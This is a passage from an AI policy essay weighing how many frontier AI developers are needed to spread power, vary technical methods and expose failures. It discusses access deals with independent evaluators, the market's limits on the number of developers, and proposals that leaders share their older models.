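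Independent evaluators avoid some of the problems with rivals and can see more. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team, although Anthropic can ask METR to remove certain confidential information before publishing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has signed agreements that let METR and three other organisations study unreleased models, source code and training data. Neither company would be likely to give a competitor this much access. But *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes doubts about evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, so a rival with its own models and computing power has less to lose than they do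 by publishing bad news.

### How many developers each argument needs

| Benefit | Developers needed at the frontier | What could replace additional ones |
|---|---|---|
| no company has decisive power | two or three that are independent | capable followers, or a duty to share older models |
| no state has decisive power | at least one in each of several countries | a project that several governments control jointly |
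| a safety-focused developer sets an example | one | safety teams at incumbents, if they have real authority |
| systems do not share one flaw | one for each promising method | smaller laboratories that test new methods |
| somebody exposes failures | two | independent evaluators with enough access |

The only reason to want many developers is the variety of methods they would try, and most of them could test their ideas on small models first. A new method would need a frontier developer only once it worked well enough to justify a large training run. An incumbent could also adopt the method, although the result would then be one more product from the same company.

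The market may not support many frontier developers. Forethought points out that a second developer can cover its costs only if total revenue is at least twice the cost of building the model. By the same reasoning, if a frontier model costs $20 billion a year to develop and total revenue is $100 billion a year, at most five equal developers could cover their costs.

Followers can limit a leader's power at a lower cost. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power. At the pace of recent years, this rule would allow a lead of about a year. The best open-weight models probably lag by less than that, so Moonshot and similar companies already give customers a closer alternative than the rule would. But these companies could stop publishing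 their weights, and nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous. Requiring leaders to sell access to their older models, but not the weights, would let them withdraw a dangerous model, although customers would still depend on the leaders.
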